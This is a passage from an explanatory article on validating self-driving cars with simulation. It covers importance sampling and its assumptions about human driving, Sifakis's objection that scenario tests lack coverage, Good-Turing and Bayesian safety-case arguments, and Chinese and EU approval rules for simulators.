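The same method makes paired tests more useful, because a track crew can spend all 200 runs on hard braking instead of waiting for it to happen. If those pairs contain no false pass, the false-pass rate during hard braking is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. Hard braking occurs in 1 of 10,000 encounters, so it contributes fewer than 1.5 false passes per million encounters. The developer still needs evidence that false passes do not occur in ordinary encounters.

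Choosing which situations to simulate more often is hard, because the best choice depends on where the driving software fails, and the test is meant to find that out. Fremont and colleagues describe earlier work that used a substitute model of the tested car, based on human driving data. They object that such a model may miss the subtleties of software that relies on machine learning. If the software's weaknesses differ from the substitute's, the weights remain correct, but the developer uses most of the runs on the wrong situations and gets a less precise estimate.

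Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding cars to choose dangerous manoeuvres at the most informative moments. Most moments in a drive don't affect whether the car crashes, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data and connected the critical ones. They then tested a real automated car in simulated traffic on highway and urban tracks. They report that their method evaluates a car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. At that rate, a test equivalent to 275 million miles would take between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

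### What the weights assume about people

The weight *p*/*q* is correct only if *p* is the true frequency on the road. In the hard-braking example, if drivers actually brake hard in 1 of 2,000 encounters, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. Running more simulations would make the developer more confident in the estimate without correcting the error.

Errors grow when a crash requires several unusual actions in a row. Suppose another driver has to drift, speed up and then brake, and the recorded frequency of each action, given the ones before it, is half the true value. The sequence's weight is the product of the three frequencies, so it is an eighth of what it should be. Feng and colleagues' method estimates these frequencies from recordings of ordinary human driving, so the recordings have to include enough rare behaviour.

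The estimate is also valid only if other drivers treat the tested car the way drivers in the recordings treated the cars around them. If they learn that it always yields, and cut in at 80% of merges instead of 10%, every weight for a cut-in is too small by a factor of eight. Importance sampling makes the estimate faster but doesn't correct for this change in frequency.

Some dangers may hardly appear in the sample. Suppose one driver in a million reverses towards the tested car, and the policy always crashes when this happens, which doubles the true crash rate in the example. If the test includes this danger only once in 10 million runs, 20,000 runs have a 0.2% chance of including it, so the estimate will almost certainly be half the true rate. If the danger does appear, that one crash has a weight of 10 and makes the estimate about 250 times the true rate.

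### Sifakis's objection

Weights correct for how often known situations occur, but a developer may not know all the situations that matter. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, made this objection in an October 2026 interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Xiao 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*). Asked about American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, he said they were technically meaningless as proof of safety. He argued that simulated miles need a demonstrated connection to real ones and a description of the weather, road conditions and vehicle.

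Sifakis's more fundamental objection is that nobody has a theory of *coverage* for self-driving cars, a way to show that the tests include every kind of dangerous situation. Without one, he sees no scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe. He has a professional interest in the subject because he advises the robotaxi operator Caocao Mobility, which is starting a research project on trustworthy decisions, but his objection doesn't depend on that role.

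Coverage is difficult because manoeuvres and conditions can combine in so many ways. Sifakis estimates that a self-driving car uses about 15 kinds of manoeuvre. Developers can check these one at a time, but they also have to check sequences of them. There are 225 ways to perform two manoeuvres in a row and 759,375 ways to perform five, without varying the speed, the weather or the other road users. Even the single crossing in Fremont and colleagues' test has 48,000 cases if a tester varies each of its three settings in steps of a tenth.

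A developer can avoid some of this difficulty because it doesn't always have to test every value. In the braking test, policy A could stop on any surface that allowed a deceleration of at least 2.5 metres per second squared, so one calculation covers an unlimited number of surfaces. The developer can also remove some situations by restricting where the car drives, as Waymo did when it stopped using motorways.

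Even in ordinary software, coverage is a weaker guarantee than Sifakis's comparison suggests. A test suite can run every line of a program and still miss bugs, because a line that works for one input can fail for another. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cites an older software-testing paper titled "Partition testing does not inspire confidence". Partition testing divides the possible inputs into groups and tries examples from each. Similarly, a developer who has tested a self-driving car on one example of every type of junction still doesn't know how often the car fails at each type.

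### The reply from safety cases

The best reply to Sifakis is that a developer can limit the probability of an untested danger without listing every danger. A *safety case* can contain this kind of argument. Waymo describes its safety case as a formal explanation of how it decides that a car is safe enough to drive without a human driver, including its methods, measurements and test results. Simulated results are one piece of evidence among several in a safety case, and the developer has to explain why they apply to the road.

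A method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's can estimate how often a car will meet a type of encounter missing from the scenario list. If a developer sorts *N* recorded encounters into types, the chance that the next encounter belongs to a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by *N*. For example, if 20 types occur only once in 100,000 recorded encounters, about one encounter in 5,000 will be of a new type. If the car crashes in 1% of these new encounters, they will cause about one crash per 500,000 encounters overall.

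At 100 encounters an hour, that is one crash in 5,000 hours, compared with one in 2,000 for the example driver. This would be a useful safety argument even though the developer has not named the missing situations, but it depends on two difficult estimates. The 1% has to come from testing the car in situations its developers did not prepare it for, and the number of new types depends on how finely the developer sorts situations. If "person in the road" is a single type, a police officer directing traffic will never count as new. The argument is also far too weak to support a claim about deaths, which are much rarer than crashes.

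A safety case can also make road miles count for more. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock treated the car as if only its mileage were known. Developers take many precautions first, so he and his colleagues instead calculate how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already have.

Suppose the developers are 90% sure that their car has a tenth of human drivers' death rate, and think that otherwise it has twice the human rate. The safer car would have a 90% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, and the more dangerous one would have an 11% chance. If no one dies in that distance, the developers can be 98.6% sure that they have the safer car. If they had started out only 50% sure, they could now be 89% sure.

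This calculation needs far fewer than 275 million miles, but its result depends heavily on the initial 90%. If that figure comes mainly from simulation, the same false pass repeated across thousands of runs can make the developers too confident before the car has driven anywhere. Paired tests, which can correct a failure rate, are therefore also part of the evidence for the 90%.

### What approval rules ask of a simulator

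Sifakis sees regulation as one way forward. He contrasts China, which is writing rules and testing whether cars comply, with the United States, where manufacturers usually publish their own test and simulation mileage. He thinks the American approach leaves no clear rule for how a company should prove safety. American operators must report crashes to NHTSA, but a simulator's mistakes show up in those reports only after the cars are on the road.

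China published a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, effective 1 July 2027. According to Xiao, a proposed revision of the country's road traffic law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the automated system is active. That would give companies a reason to care about false passes even where no inspector has checked the simulator.

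The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, deal with the simulator directly. A manufacturer that relies on simulated tests has to support them with a *credibility assessment*, which examines five properties:

- capability: what the simulator can model, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces measured data
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
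- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the car and the conditions in which the car will drive

United Nations guidelines for validating automated driving use the same approach. Paired tests mainly provide evidence of a simulator's accuracy. They are evidence of its fitness for purpose only if the pairs resemble the driving that the manufacturer wants approved. A simulator could accurately reproduce a car's path along an empty motorway and still be unfit for testing how the car turns across a pedestrian's path.
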